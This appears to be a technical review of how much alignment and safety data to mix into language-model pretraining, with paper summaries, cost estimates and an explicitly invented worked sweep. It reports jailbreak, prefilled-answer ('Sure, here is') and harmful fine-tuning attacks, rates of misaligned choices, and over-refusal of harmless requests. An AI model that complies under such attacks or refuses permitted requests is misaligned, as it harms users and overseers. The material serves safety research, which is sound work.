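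This seems to favour putting alignment data in pretraining, but the theory depends on the size of each dataset and has no term for when the model trains on it. An alignment corpus with 1% of the pretraining tokens is still small, so its effects could be easy to disturb. Ji and colleagues also didn't vary alignment data in pretraining, so their experiments can't show whether training on it early would protect those effects.

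### Different starting points for safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the point at which safety data entered training, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and texts on moral education. In some versions, a special tag marked harmful content. The safety data started after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and until then the models trained only on text judged safe. A fourth model trained only on this text for the whole run.

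| Start of safety data | Training tokens after the start | Average on seven capability tests | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Starting early didn't harm capability. Much of the difference in average scores comes from TriviaQA, perhaps because the rewritten pages kept facts that the safe text lacked.

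The best point to introduce safety data depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The differences were clearest after further fine-tuning on mathematics, where starting at 20% gave the best results with ordinary sampling.

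Sam and colleagues also tested SafeBeam, which generates several continuations in parallel and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the tag for harmful content. With SafeBeam, the safest models had safety data from the start, probably because they had more training in linking the tag to harmful text. However, SafeBeam worked better against attacks that optimise a string of characters to break a particular model when safety data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. A sweep over starting points would therefore give different results depending on how the same model is run.

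Starting later also meant training on less safety data. The model that started 60% of the way through training had half as many tokens left as the one that started at 20%. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't steadily improve with the amount of safety data, and conclude that timing matters too. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because safety could rise and then fall as the amount of data increases even if timing has no effect. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens by using a higher share of safety data in the models that start later. The error ranges for ordinary sampling seem to cover only repeated sampling from the same models, so they leave out variation between training runs.

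### Why late insertion did better in one experiment

After post-training, the models that Tice and colleagues trained on aligned documents only at the very end did nearly as well as those trained on them throughout (15% misaligned choices against 13%). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a large advantage for starting early, but it did not test a separate final stage. Its result is more comparable to that of Tice and colleagues' midtraining-only model, which was 11 points worse than the one trained on aligned documents throughout. Both experiments therefore found that midtraining alone was worse, though the size of the gap differed.

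Token counts don't explain why that final stage worked so well. The early and late reflection models trained on the same reflections, but Tice and colleagues trained their early model on about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents and their final-stage model on only 0.5 billion. The larger count should have favoured the early model. The effect may level off well before 5.5 billion tokens, in which case the additional documents would have made little difference.

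The type of test is a more plausible explanation. The aligned documents closely resemble the article questions, so a final stage could teach the model almost exactly what the test measures. The reflection experiment, by contrast, had no training documents about its test dilemmas. This can't be the full explanation, though, because early reflections also led to better results on the constitution questions, which the training data did address.

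The data format differed too. The aligned documents describe AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, while most reflections comment on ordinary web pages. A model might quickly learn a specific lesson about AI conduct but need much longer to form general values from millions of short comments. On the constitution questions, third-person comments in the smaller reflection run worked about as poorly as having no comments at all. But Tice and colleagues got large effects from documents about AI systems, so the third person can't be the problem in itself.

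Post-training probably also explains some of the difference. Tice and colleagues used a standard mix of conversations that didn't match their aligned documents. In the reflection experiment, the early advantage on the dilemmas also depended on matching answers. A developer could test this explanation by giving the models from both experiments both kinds of post-training.

In all three pretraining experiments, every model given safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, even when the data was introduced early. The experiments therefore can't show whether values learned early would persist through a long stretch of ordinary text without more safety data.

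### What a proxy study of behaviour has to report

A reader can judge whether a proxy result is likely to hold for a larger model only if the study reports:

- **Whether the proxy can do the test.** This includes its score on questions in the same format with uncontroversial answers, its accuracy in predicting what aligned and misaligned systems would do, and any preference for a letter or position.
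- **The size and length of each run.** With two or more scales, at least one comparison should change the parameters or the token budget alone.
- **The dose and its timing.** The study should give the share, the token count, the passes, the start and end of the alignment data, and which tokens count towards the loss.
- **Results before and after post-training.** The study should describe the post-training data, including who or what wrote the answers, and test at least one other recipe.
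- **Each behaviour separately.** Jailbreak resistance, choices in familiar situations and choices in unfamiliar ones can respond differently to the same data, and an average would hide this.
- **The spread between training runs.** Repeating the control and one treated mixture with new seeds is the minimum, and both should go through post-training before the comparison.
- **Results after harmless further training.** The study should repeat the tests with and without some safety examples in the new data, and check that the model can still answer in the required format.

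## Setting the share when safety and capability both count

A study that measures each behaviour separately produces several results for each alignment share h, but the developer still has to choose one share. In the simplest case, the two results are capability C(h), such as an average benchmark score, and the rate of misaligned choices p(h).

### Three ways to state the choice

- With a weighted sum, the developer sets a weight w and picks the mixture with the highest C(h) − w · p(h).
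- With a limit, the developer picks the lowest p(h) among mixtures that score at most d points below the control on capability. The roles can also be swapped.
- With the Pareto set, the developer keeps every mixture that no other mixture beats, then chooses among them by judgement. One mixture beats another if it does at least as well on both responses and better on at least one.

Suppose four runs gave these results, which are invented and contain no noise:

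| Mixture | Capability | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| A: no alignment data | 50 | 40% |
| B: 0.5% alignment data, all domains give way | 47 | 20% |
| C: 2% alignment data, all domains give way | 46 | 10% |
| D: 0.5% alignment data, mathematics alone gives way | 44 | 20% |

B beats D, so D is out. A, B and C form the Pareto set.

The weight w is the number of benchmark points that the developer would give up to lower misaligned choices by one percentage point. Subtracting one percentage from the other sets w to 1, which treats an extra deception in a hundred scenarios as no worse than an extra wrong answer in a hundred trivia questions. Rescaling both responses to run from 0 to 1 across the sweep hides this judgement and makes w depend on which mixtures are in the sweep. With equal weights after rescaling, w would be 6/30 = 0.2 if the sweep includes D and 4/30 = 0.13 if it doesn't,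 even though nobody would choose D.

A weighted sum can also miss good mixtures. B scores higher than A only if w is above 0.15, and higher than C only if w is below 0.1, so no weight selects B. Instead, the recommended share jumps from zero to 2% as w passes 0.13. The sum skips B because B lies slightly below the straight line from A to C on a plot of the two responses. The developer is training only one target model, so they can't average the results of A and C instead. A developer who can accept losing at most three points of capability should choose B, and a limit with d = 3 selects it.

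Among Tice and colleagues' post-trained models, no weighting of safety and capability would select the one trained without most AI text. On both measures, it falls between the ordinary model and the one given aligned documents after midtraining.

A limit is also a value judgement, but it is in units people can argue about. The limit needs a margin for noise. If it is a loss of 2 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.8, the measured loss must be below about 0.7 points to give 95% confidence that the true loss is within the limit. With a limit of 1 point, the model with alignment data would have to score about 0.3 points better than the control.

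### The cost of displaced text

In a run of fixed length, alignment data displaces other text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fits a scaling law that can be used to estimate how much this raises the loss. In this law, usually named after the paper's Chinchilla model, the amount of training data D contributes B/D^β to the loss, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

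At 1 trillion tokens, D^0.28 is about 2,291, so the data term is 410.7/2,291 = 0.179. Removing 1% of the tokens multiplies the data term by 0.99^−0.28 = 1.0028, which raises the loss by 0.179 × 0.0028, or about 0.0005 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing 3% raises the loss by 0.0015 nats, and removing 10% raises it by 0.005.

In this formula, losing 1% of the text has the same effect as stopping training 1% early, which nobody would expect to lower benchmark scores by several points. The estimate is also slightly pessimistic, because it assumes that alignment documents teach the model nothing about language in general.

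The 0.3% estimate assumes that all domains shrink together. In the earlier example, the whole percentage point comes from Olmo 3's mathematical web pages. If the loss on mathematics follows the same power law in mathematical tokens, the data term for mathematics would then rise by 15% instead.

Tice and colleagues added their documents to the ordinary text without removing any of it, so displaced text can't explain the drop of 2 to 4 benchmark points they measured.

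### Other causes of a drop in capability

Tice and colleagues suggest that their web corpus was unusually hard to improve on. Its creators had tuned it on benchmarks that include four of the seven in the comparison, so adding almost anything else could move the mixture away from that optimum. The scores fit this explanation fairly well, since the model with aligned documents throughout lost an average of 7 points on those four benchmarks and only 1 on the other three.

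The same scores also look noisy. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 6 points in both models with late insertion, but by only 2 in the model that trained on about ten times as many aligned documents. On easy science questions, the late-insertion models fell by 2 points and the other model by 11. The researchers say reshuffling the data may have caused some of the fluctuation, but they couldn't afford repeated runs to measure it.

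A further possibility is interference, in which the documents teach something that gets in the way of other tasks. A model might, for example, start treating an ordinary question as a test of its values. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding 1% of different kinds of text:

| Extra text | Score if any departure from the tuned corpus hurts | Score if the alignment content interferes |
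|---|---|---|
| More of the same web text | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Synthetic documents about gardening, from the same generators and in the same formats | Lower | Unchanged |
| Alignment documents | Lower | Lower |

Each row needs runs with several seeds. If the rows differ no more than runs of the same row with different seeds do, the drop was noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds and three runs per row, the difference between two rows has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is small enough to confirm a drop of 4 points but not one of 2. Nine runs would cost about $360,000 at the price of Tice and colleagues' runs. Adding the text only in midtraining, starting from one shared pretrained model, would cost roughly a tenth of that.

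### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed far more than 1% of the data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, released under the name SafeLM, on educational web pages, code discussions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers scored the web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score because missing a harmful page seemed worse to them than flagging a harmless one. They then made four changes:

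- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in a safer context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. A page displaying an old postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten collection has over 100 billion tokens.
- Pages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses and explains why.
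- The model turned those dialogues into educational articles, called moral education data.
- A warning tag appeared at random positions in unsafe text, for use with SafeBeam, the generation method that Sam and colleagues later tested.

All models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples. At that point they all resisted direct harmful requests well. The differences appeared only after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems:

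| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning | Average on nine capability tests | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% |

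Adding the tags and SafeBeam cut attack success to about 8%. Using the tags only in instruction tuning left it at about 30%. Tagging 5% of positions worked better than tagging 3% or 10%, so more tags did not always help.

Training only on the safest pages made the model easier to attack, a result similar to that of the toxic-data sweep described earlier. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered attack success by 5 points, while refusals lowered it by 8.5 and rewritten pages by 10. These numbers also depend on the order in which they added the ingredients.

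The full recipe beats both the raw data and the safest pages on attack success and average capability. Compared with rewritten pages alone, it scores 0.6 benchmark points lower but reduces attack success by 13.6 points, so it is the better choice if attack success has a weight above 0.044 relative to capability. But the GSM8K score drops from 7.7% to 4.7%, which the average doesn't show. With 1,319 test problems, that drop is about three standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. A developer who cares about mathematics should set a separate limit on how far that score can fall.

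### Refusals and stronger attacks

Maini and colleagues tested for over-refusal with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no increase, although their introduction mentions a modest one. If a model refuses 20% of such requests, the difference in refusal rate between two models has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an increase of 5 points.

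The later *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* experiment measured much more over-refusal on other test sets. The released SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports 13.6 to 17.2% for its own small models. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better than those models but scored lowest on the constitution questions, which it had not been trained on. When the researchers applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, over-refusal fell to 17.3% and attack success rose. Attributing the 33.2% to the pretraining mixture in a sweep would therefore have been largely wrong.

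The effect of starting safety data early also depends on how the developer samples from the model. Sam and colleagues found that with ordinary sampling, an early start slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests. With SafeBeam, it modestly increased those refusals, but the answers the model did give were more helpful.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLM against stronger attacks, alongside a conventionally trained model and one trained with the paper's own method, which inserts a short safety verdict after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. All three models almost never complied with direct harmful requests, but SafeLM often did when the attacker wrote the first words of its answer, such as "Sure, here is". After SafeLM was fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks on it succeeded more than 75% of the time, or more than 60% with SafeBeam.

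Attacks on their own model succeeded 7% of the time in that last test, but the rate was this low only because the developer controlled both the fine-tuning service and the chat format. Without that control, the attack success rate rose to 79.5%, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to about 21%. The ranking of two mixtures can therefore depend on what the developer lets attackers do.

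Li and colleagues also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful act is to name a drug that causes a given injury. After such statements were removed from pretraining, models could still work them out from ordinary statements about side effects. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time with a prefilled answer and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. The safety verdicts kept accuracy at 75%, with attack success rates of 8% and 2%, respectively. In this experiment, accuracy fell because the removed text contained facts the model needed, and a displacement calculation based on token counts can't detect that kind of loss.

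"Safety" in a sweep covers at least four responses: resistance to direct requests, resistance to stronger attacks, choices in dilemmas, and willingness to answer harmless questions. The Pareto set quickly becomes useless as a filter as responses are added. If 15 mixtures had random results that were independent across responses, an average of 3.3 mixtures would be in the set with two responses, 6.3 with three and 11.3 with five. In practice, the developer has to optimise one response and set limits on the others.

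### Mixture methods with several objectives

Mixture research usually optimises for a single objective, the validation loss. In their survey, Chen and colleagues also describe UtiliMax, a method that borrows from portfolio theory to balance the expected usefulness of the domains against risk. "Risk" here has its financial meaning and does not refer to harmful behaviour.

Some newer methods combine several measures of capability. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) approximates the loss on a candidate mixture by combining the predictions of models that each specialise in one domain. It uses these approximations as inputs to a regression and includes loss on test tasks in the objective. This improved scores on the tasks, but the objective still consists only of losses.

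The AutoMixer method in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to what an alignment sweep needs. Its developers sample mixtures around one they designed by hand, evaluate a proxy model on several groups of skills and fit a separate regression for each group. They then use the regressions to search for the best mixture within practical limits on the shares. A developer could add misaligned choices and over-refusal as two more groups without changing the method.

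None of these methods includes a safety response. CAMEL shows how much priorities matter even within capability by searching for a different mixture under each of four sets of benchmark weights. LogFloor, which sets a minimum for each skill, is closest to the formulation with limits. With either method, someone would still have to decide how many refusals of harmless requests are acceptable to prevent one deception.

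### How generous the share should be

A developer has little reason to keep the share of alignment data very low just because it displaces other data. Going from 1% to 3% alignment data raises loss by about 0.001, and SafeLM's average capability stayed about the same after a much larger change to its data. Too small a share could lose most of the 36-point drop in misaligned choices that Tice and colleagues measured in their base model at about 1%.

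The evidence that alignment data does little harm to capability is weak, however. With one run per model, Tice and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out a 2-point drop. SafeLM's models scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and at most 8% on school mathematics. Models that have barely learned a skill can't show how much alignment data would weaken that skill in a stronger model. The safety results are also narrow, since the same released model looked safe under direct requests and unsafe under prefilled answers.

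On balance, a developer choosing between 0.5% and 2% should worry less about the web text that alignment data displaces than about over-refusal and damage to particular skills. Both problems depend on what the documents teach and on the post-training that follows, and they could grow with the share in ways that no scaling law for loss would predict. It would therefore be a mistake to cap the share based on average capability alone. The developer should measure refusals of harmless requests at each share, after post-training, using well over 300 prompts.

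## A worked sweep for one alignment corpus

Suppose a developer is about to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and wants to know what share of the mixture should come from a 400-million-token alignment corpus. This section follows that decision from the compute budget to the final share. The sizes and prices are realistic, but all the sweep results are invented.

### The runs

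The developer considers shares of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1%, which amount to 0, 2.5, 7.5 and 25 passes through the corpus in the target run. The main proxies have 1 billion parameters and train on 20 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the target's budget. To keep the number of passes the same at each share, the developer also cuts the corpus to a fiftieth of its size, or 8 million tokens.

| Runs | Parameters | Alignment share | Different alignment tokens | Passes | Seeds |
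|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 billion | 0% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Low | 1 billion | 0.1% | 8 million | 2.5 | 3 |
| Middle | 1 billion | 0.3% | 8 million | 7.5 | 3 |
| High | 1 billion | 1% | 8 million | 25 | 3 |
| High, less repetition | 1 billion | 1% | 80 million | 2.5 | 3 |
| Small control | 300 million | 0% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Small high | 300 million | 1% | 8 million | 25 | 3 |

The alignment documents are spread evenly over each run, and the other domains keep their ratios to one another. The runs with 80 million unique alignment tokens have the same alignment share as the high runs but repeat the data a tenth as often, so comparing the two shows whether repetition weakens the effect.

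The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues generated average about 740 tokens. At that length, the cut corpus of 8 million tokens is only about 11,000 documents, so a purely random draw could miss whole topics. Friedrich and colleagues had the same problem when they cut down their image datasets, and they sampled the unsafe images by category to keep each category's share the same. The developer should do the same with the topics in the alignment corpus, and draw a new subset for each seed.

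Cutting by a factor of 50 is also well beyond the factor of 16 that Zhou and colleagues tested. But a factor of 16 requires longer proxies, and the fifteen larger runs alone would then use 13% as much compute as the target run.

### The cost

A common estimate for training compute is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the target run, this gives 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

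| Runs | Operations per run | Total | Share of the target run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main proxies | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.44 × 10²¹ | 3.4% |
| 3 proxies with less repetition | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.36 × 10²¹ | 0.9% |
| 6 small proxies | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22 × 10²¹ | 0.5% |
| All 21 | | 2.02 × 10²¹ | 4.8% |

The sweep therefore uses about 5% of the target run's compute, not counting post-training. At the hardware efficiency implied by Tice and colleagues' 20,000 H100-hours per run, that is around 1,800 GPU-hours, or $3,500 at $2 per hour. Small models often use GPUs less efficiently, so the sweep could easily cost twice as much, but that would still be small compared with the roughly $74,000 for the target run.

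The supervised post-training stage that Tice and colleagues used processes about 4 billion tokens. Running it in full on all 21 proxies would add only about 1% of the target run's compute, but it would be too long relative to their pretraining. The stage is 0.4% of the length of pretraining for the target and 20% for a proxy, which could erase an effect that would survive in the target. The developer should probably shorten the stage to about 80 million tokens for the proxies to keep the proportion at 0.4%, then repeat the full version on a few of them as a check.

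### Tokens per parameter

The proxies make the same number of passes as the target but train on fewer tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter proxies train on 20 tokens per parameter, and the target trains on 143. The 300-million-parameter proxies train on 67 because they use the same 20 billion tokens as the larger proxies. With a fixed token budget, the two proxy sizes differ only in parameter count, but this departs from the earlier recommendation to keep tokens per parameter constant for loss.

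The mismatch may not matter much for loss. When Wang and colleagues varied several training settings of their proxies, the ranking of datasets depended most on the learning rate and less on tokens per parameter. The mismatch is more worrying for behaviour, because the advantage of early value reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* was much larger in the run with more tokens per parameter, although that run also used a larger model.

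A short run can hide an effect. When Friedrich and colleagues trained image generators, the models with 0%, 0.6% and 1.21% unsafe images in their training data all produced about 33.5% unsafe outputs a quarter of the way through training. Stopping there would have suggested that shares up to 1.21% make no difference, but by the end the rates were 15.6%, 18.4% and 20.0%.

The direct check is to train two 1-billion-parameter models on 143 billion tokens each, one with no alignment data and one with 0.3%, using an alignment corpus cut to 57 million tokens. Training both would cost about 4% as much as the target run, nearly as much as the whole sweep, but is probably the best use of any money left over.

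### A pilot with two runs

The developer should begin with one control and one run at 1%, and compare them before training the other nineteen models. If the two models make about the same number of misaligned choices, or can't identify what a well-behaved AI would do in the scenarios, the proxies are too weak and the rest of the sweep would be wasted. A sweep stopped at that point uses 0.6% of the target's compute.

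This could well happen. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens barely differed on unfamiliar dilemmas, and the proxies here are smaller and train on a fifth as much text. The results below optimistically assume that the pilot worked.

### The invented results

These are averages over three seeds, measured after post-training. The capability score is an average over benchmarks, and the last column is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

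| Share | Passes | Misaligned choices | Capability | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 42% | 45.0 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 34% | 45.1 | 6% |
| 0.3% | 7.5 | 26% | 44.7 | 7% |
| 1% | 25 | 17% | 43.6 | 12% |
| 1%, less repetition | 2.5 | 15% | 43.8 | 12% |

Suppose that the true rate of misaligned choices has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The difference between two averages of three runs then has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 2-point gap between the last two rows is smaller than that, so the sweep doesn't show that repetition weakens the effect, though it can't rule out a loss of about 5 points. If the last row had been 7% instead of 15%, the developer would have had a good reason to write more documents before raising the share.

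The small proxies made misaligned choices 44% of the time with no alignment data and 31% with a 1% share, a drop of 13 points. The larger proxies started at 42% and dropped by 25 points. The 12-point difference between the two drops is more than three standard errors, so the effect seems to grow with model size. But two sizes aren't enough to show how the trend continues. A straight line against the logarithm of model size predicts a drop of 44 points at 7 billion parameters, which is more than the larger proxies' starting rate. The direction of the trend is somewhat encouraging, but the developer shouldn't use it to estimate the size of the drop in a larger model.

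### The fitted curve

Of the curve shapes discussed for rates, a Hill function with n = 1 fits these results well. With rounded constants, and h in percent, it is

p(h) = 42 − 32 · h / (0.3 + h).

The rate starts at 42% and falls toward a floor of 10%, reaching the halfway point at a share of 0.3%. The curve gives 34%, 26% and 17.4% at the three nonzero shares, and it is within half a percentage point of all four measured rates. This is weak evidence for the formula, because a formula with three constants can nearly always fit four points closely.

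Suppose the developer hopes for a rate of 20%. Solving 42 − 32h/(0.3 + h) = 20 gives h = 0.66%. To find out how far to trust this number, they can move one measurement at a time by 3 points and fit all three constants again:

| Changed result | Fitted floor | Share with half the effect | Share needed for a 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rounded constants) | 10% | 0.30% | 0.66% |
| 31% instead of 34% at 0.1% | 13% | 0.21% | 0.61% |
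| 37% instead of 34% at 0.1% | 6% | 0.42% | 0.67% |
| 23% instead of 26% at 0.3% | 11% | 0.23% | 0.55% |
| 29% instead of 26% at 0.3% | 5% | 0.51% | 0.73% |
| 14% instead of 17% at 1% | 2% | 0.44% | 0.53% |
| 20% instead of 17% at 1% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.96% |

Moving the control by 3 points in either direction hardly matters, with answers of 0.62% and 0.66%.

A shift of this size would be ordinary. The standard error calculated earlier for an average of three runs is 1.8 points, so there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the four averages is off by 3 points or more.

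The floor could apparently be anywhere from 2% to 15%, so the developer has learned very little about what a much larger share would achieve. The estimated share needed for a 20% rate varies less because it lies between two tested shares, but it still ranges from 0.53% to 0.96% depending on the result at 1%. If there is money for more seeds, most should be run at the 1% share.

### The capability limit and the choice

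Before the sweep, the developer decided to accept a drop of at most 1.5 points in capability and a rise of at most 3 percentage points in refusals of harmless requests. Within those limits, they want the lowest rate of misaligned choices.

Suppose capability varies by 0.6 points between seeds. The difference from the control then has a standard error of 0.5 points, so to leave a margin for noise, the measured loss must be no more than about 0.7 points. The 0.3% share lost 0.3 points and passes. The 1% share lost 1.4 points, which is just inside the limit without that margin but fails with it. It also raised refusals from 6% to 12%, so running more seeds on the capability tests wouldn't make it pass.

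The developer should therefore choose 0.3% for now. In the target run, that is 3 billion tokens, or 7.5 passes through the full corpus. None of the changes in the last table would alter this choice, because it depends on the two limits, not on the exact shape of the curve.

A share between 0.3% and 1% may be better. The curve predicts a rate of about 21% at a share of 0.6%, but the sweep did not measure capability or refusals there, and drawing a straight line between the neighbouring measurements would be a guess. Three more proxies at 0.6% would use 0.9% of the target run's compute. If they stay within both limits, the developer should move up to 0.6%, which means 15 passes over the alignment corpus in the target run.

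The 26% measured at the chosen share does not predict the target model's result, because the target has seven times as many parameters and, at the same share, trains on 50 times as many alignment tokens. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed quantity of documents is enough to influence larger models. If it is, 0.3% of a trillion tokens may be more than the target needs. That would waste little compute, but the developer should still check the target for refusals of harmless requests before release.

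### Warning signs

The invented sweep went smoothly. A real one may not, and some problems should send the developer back to the cluster before they fit anything:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next run |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds disagree, for example 16%, 26% and 36% at the same share | The share is on a steep part of the curve, or the result depends on which documents the seed drew | Two more seeds with the same subset of documents, then two new subsets with the same seed |
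| The order of the shares reverses between 300 million and 1 billion parameters | The smaller model can't follow the test, or the learning rate suits one mixture better | The two leading shares at both sizes with a second learning rate, then a pair at 3 billion parameters if the reversal remains |
| Loss on held-out alignment documents improves but behaviour doesn't | The model has learned the style of the documents and not the conduct they describe, or it is too small to apply what it learned | A control and a 1% run with a larger model, then a 1% run with rewritten documents if behaviour still doesn't change |
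| The effect vanishes after post-training | Post-training is too long for a short proxy, or its answers have little in common with the alignment documents | The same base models with a shorter recipe, then with answers that match the documents |

A sweep that tracks only loss can easily miss disagreement between seeds, because a steady loss or quality score is weak evidence that behaviour is steady too. When Zhou and colleagues trained ten configurations of their largest model with three seeds each, the loss never varied by more than 0.0085. Friedrich and colleagues' image generators converged to similar quality scores across datasets, but their unsafe rates differed by up to 10 points.

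If the order reverses between the two model sizes, the developer shouldn't average their results, since the average would describe neither model. The developer should put more trust in the larger model's results, but only if that model passes a simple comprehension check on the scenarios.

For the third problem, the developer can save money by checking the runs they already have. If the model trained with 80 million different tokens behaves better than the one with 8 million, heavy repetition is probably the cause, and the developer may not need a larger model.

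The last problem takes the least compute to investigate, because the developer can post-train the saved base models again. Checking only the order of the shares can miss part of the problem. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their image generators on about 3,000 attractive pictures, none of them unsafe, and the unsafe rate rose for every model. At full dataset size, the models kept their order, but the gap between those trained on 0% and 1.21% unsafe images shrank from about 4 points to 1.3. A developer should therefore compare both the order of the shares and the size of the effect before and after post-training.

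### Judging someone else's optimum

Most developers will read about more sweeps than they run. A claim such as "0.5% alignment data is optimal" is hard to use without answers to these questions:

- What did the researchers optimise? Zhou and colleagues, who minimised loss, state plainly that they don't know whether the same mixtures would be best for other tasks.
- Did they test shares on both sides of the winner? If the best share was the largest one they tried, they have found a lower bound.
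- How much better is the winner than its neighbours? For Zhou and colleagues' largest model, 15% WikiText had the lowest loss, but resampling the validation text couldn't separate it from 20%. "Between 15% and 20%" would be a fairer summary.
- How many training runs are behind each point, and do the error bars include the variation between them?
- How often did the proxies repeat the corpus, and how often will the target? Chen and colleagues compare seven configurations of mixing methods in *Olmix* and list only one that takes repetition into account.
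- What text did the alignment data replace?
- Which documents were in the corpus? In Friedrich and colleagues' unmodified dataset, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in unsafe outputs. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. An optimum for one alignment corpus may not suit another with different topics.
- Did the researchers test the fitted curve on a share it had not been fitted to? Friedrich and colleagues present their last dataset as a validation of their curve, which predicted the result to within about 0.1 points. But that dataset had 9.6% unsafe images, and so did one of the earlier six. The prediction confirms that dataset size mattered little at that share. It says almost nothing about whether the curve is right at 0.3% or 3%.
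- Did they measure behaviour after post-training, and does their recipe resemble yours? If the answer to either part is no, treat the claimed optimum as one more candidate share for your own sweep.
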